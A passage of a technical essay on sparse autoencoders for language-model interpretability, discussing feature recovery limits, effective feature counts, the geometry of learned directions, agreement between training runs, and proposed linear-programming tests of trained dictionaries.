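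Peng and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect small dictionaries to contain the most common features. They prove that a near-optimal SAE with N features and the right k recovers every feature whose activation frequency exceeds a constant times T, where T is the sum of the activation frequencies of all the model's features outside the N most common. T is also the average number of these less common features active per input, so rare features can make T large if there are enough of them.

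*Superposition as Lossy Compression* estimates the number of stored features from their use. It adds up each SAE feature's strength over a dataset and divides by the total for all features, which gives shares pᵢ. The effective number of features is

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

F is 1,000 if 1,000 features have equal shares, and much smaller if a few features dominate. In toy models with known features, the estimate from SAEs had a correlation of 0.94 with the reference values.

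For the output of an early MLP in Pythia-70M, about 21,000 SAE features were active somewhere in the data. The paper's text gives the effective number of features, F, as 5,600, but one of its figures shows a peak of 10,000, or about 20 per dimension. This discrepancy has little effect on the threshold, since in 512 dimensions, 5,600 random directions allow about 119 active features and 10,000 allow about 97. The residual stream had fewer effective features than the MLPs.

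F estimates how many features the model stores and uses, so it is relevant to N and δ. It does not measure k, because 1,000 equally used features give F = 1,000 whether 5 or 500 are active at once. F also depends on the SAE. In a test on a synthetic task with a moderate sparsity penalty, F levelled off as the dictionary grew, but with a weak penalty it kept growing.

The same paper found no superposition in small transformers that reverse or sort sequences. Compressing the reversal model's residual stream from 45 dimensions left about 12 effective features. Below 12 dimensions, this number, F, fell with the width, and the model eventually stopped working. Superposition is probably absent because these tasks need most of their features at every step, so their codes are not sparse.

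### Learned directions can be harder to separate

The thresholds in the table assume random directions. Nelson and colleagues measure how far learned directions depart from random ones. For each activation, they take the 2k features with the largest readings before the TopK step. In effect, they add up the squared cosines between each feature's direction and the others, then average these sums over the 2k features. The result is zero if the directions are perpendicular.

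For random directions, the expected value is (2k − 1)/d, which is 79/768 ≈ 0.103 for k = 40 and d = 768. The synthetic dictionaries with independent directions gave 0.098 to 0.106. The TopK SAEs gave 0.183 on Pythia-160M and 0.163 on the vision model DINOv2. In Pythia-160M, the typical cosine between competing features is therefore about 0.048, compared with 0.036 for random directions. For a one-step readout, this has roughly the same effect as reducing the width from 768 to 430.

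Nelson and colleagues call the underlying condition an approximate restricted isometry property because it covers only combinations of features that occur in the data. Their measure is an average, so a single pair of nearly parallel directions can have little effect on it. With 80 features, two directions with a cosine of 0.99 add only about 0.025 to the value, yet they are almost impossible to tell apart under noise.

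The synthetic experiments suggest that correlated directions make recovery harder. The researchers ran orthogonal matching pursuit, which refits all selected strengths after each selection, on dictionaries from separately trained signed SAEs. The supports it found had an overlap (shared features divided by features in either support) of 0.914 when the true directions were independent and 0.675 when they were clustered. The SAEs also had to learn the dictionaries, so the drop does not come from decoding alone.

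Correlation does not always lower the limit. A shared positive component can make nonnegative codes unique, as in the row-of-ones example. Some of the correlation in learned dictionaries may also come from setting k too low. The net effect of correlation on the threshold for a real residual stream is unknown.

### Features that occur together

With random directions, every support of a given size has the same chance of failing. Co-occurrence between features therefore doesn't change the expected failure rate, as long as it is unrelated to the directions. It lowers the limit when features that are often active together have unusually similar directions, and raises it when their directions are unusually distinct.

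Co-occurrence also makes the uniform threshold less relevant. A trillion tokens contain at most 10^12 different supports, out of more than 10^620 possible supports of size 213. Decoding all the supports that occur requires a failure probability well below 10^−12 for each, which is far less demanding than the 10^−620 required to cover every possible support. For random directions, the limit for text that a model processes should therefore lie above the uniform threshold.

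Some co-occurrence creates an ambiguity that no decoder can resolve. If a specific feature j is never active without its parent i, then for any λ ≥ 0

zᵢaᵢ + zⱼaⱼ = (zᵢ + λzⱼ)aᵢ + zⱼ(aⱼ − λaᵢ).

Both sides describe the same activations using the same active features with nonnegative strengths, but assign different directions to feature j. Peng and colleagues point out that the pattern of activity, but not the directions, can still be recovered.

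### Normalisation layers

Most current models rescale the residual stream vector x before passing it to a layer. RMSNorm, a common choice, divides x by the root mean square of its coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant. The layer's input therefore does not depend on the length of x.

Rescaling x does not lower the noiseless limits. Dividing x by a positive number divides every feature strength by the same number, so only the overall scale of the strengths is lost. The support and the ratios between strengths stay the same, and whether least-sum decoding succeeds depends only on the support. Multiplying the coordinates by nonzero constants changes x and the dictionary together, so the same codes remain possible.

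LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which removes one dimension. This hardly matters for random directions in 4,096 dimensions. But if the half-space condition holds only because every direction has a positive component along (1, 1, …, 1), the subtraction removes that component and uniqueness may fail.

### Do separately trained SAEs agree?

If each activation had only one possible code and SAEs recovered it, two SAEs trained from different random initializations should recover the same features. Nelson and colleagues found an overlap of 0.398 for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, which means that two runs shared about 23 of their 40 active features.

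This limits how accurate both runs can be. If exactly 40 features were truly active, the two supports could contain at most 40 + 23 = 63 correct entries out of 80, so on average at least eight of the 40 features in each support would be wrong. Agreement would not prove correctness, since two runs can make the same mistake.

A better solver did not help on real activations. With the learned TopK dictionaries, orthogonal matching pursuit had an overlap of 0.350 between runs, lower than the SAE encoders' 0.398. Penalising overlap between directions in a signed SAE reduced the isometry measure from 0.183 to 0.114, close to the value for random directions. The overlap between runs then rose from 0.398 to 0.472 for matching pursuit but fell from 0.631 to 0.526 for the SAE's encoder. The five-step encoder had a lower reconstruction error, but its overlap was only 0.375. Nelson and colleagues suspect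 that the remaining instability is largely an optimisation problem.

They also prove that two SAEs must learn nearly the same dictionary and codes if their errors are small enough, their dictionaries satisfy the approximate isometry condition, and the features occur in varied combinations. These SAEs leave 15% to 18% of the squared length unexplained, so the theorem gives little assurance about them.

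Peng and colleagues found more agreement between dictionaries of different sizes. They trained SAEs on embeddings from two models, Gemini (3,072 dimensions) and Nemotron (4,096), and counted two directions as a match if their cosine was at least 0.7. In the SAEs with 4,096 features, 72.6% of directions for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 features. When they compared activity instead of directions, the figures were 59.7% and 66.4%.

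SAEs trained on different datasets shared 26% to 59% of their directions. For principal component analysis, a standard method that does not look for sparse codes, the overlap was at most 15%, with a median of 1%. A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 45 degrees, so matching directions can still differ considerably. However, such matches almost never happen by chance in thousands of dimensions.

These results support the idea that a fixed set of directions exists, at least for common features. They do not show how many features can be active before decoding fails. They also come from embeddings, and Peng and colleagues describe testing residual streams as a natural next step.

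### Two tests for a trained dictionary

Some of these questions can be answered directly from an SAE's decoder weights. One test checks the half-space condition with a linear program. Find a vector h and a number s that

maximise s, subject to h·aᵢ ≥ s for every feature i, with every coordinate of h between −1 and 1.

The condition holds if the largest s is positive and fails if it is zero. For Qwen3-8B, the program has 4,097 unknowns and 65,536 main constraints. It should exclude features that never activate, because even one can make the condition fail.

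If the condition fails, the solver can also return nonnegative weights w with Aw = 0. These identify a group of features whose directions cancel, which researchers could inspect. If the condition holds, the distance from the origin to the convex hull of the unit-length directions equals the margin τ₀ from the discussion of noise. A tiny positive s needs care because numerical error could produce it, and even a real margin that small would offer little protection against noise.

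For the reasons given earlier, many SAEs will probably fail this test, especially those that use the mean activation as their decoder bias. If an SAE passes, sign constraints alone rule out a large class of alternative codes.

The other test plants known codes:

1. Choose k features and give them positive strengths.
2. Compute x = Az with the SAE's dictionary.
3. Decode x with a linear program that minimises the sum of the strengths, and check whether it returns the planted code.
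4. Repeat with many supports, then increase k until half the trials fail.

For random dictionaries, recovery should start to fail near k = 832 at Qwen3-8B's size and near k = 243 at Pythia-160M's size, where the linear programs are small enough to solve in large numbers. If a learned dictionary fails at a much smaller k, its directions are harder to separate than random ones. If 200 trials produced no failures, we could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.5% of supports fail.

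Random supports test the geometry alone, while supports taken from real text also include the effects of co-occurrence. Running the SAE's own encoder on the same planted activations would isolate the encoder's errors, which are the cases where the linear program recovers the code but the encoder does not. Adding reconstruction errors taken from real tokens would show how much of the noiseless capacity remains in practice.

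The synthetic experiments of Nelson and colleagues come close to this test, but they planted signed codes in artificial dictionaries and then trained SAEs on the results. There may be published runs of either test on a trained residual-stream dictionary, but the literature search for them has yet to be done. Even a successful planting test would show only that the SAE's features can be decoded at a given k, not that the model uses them.
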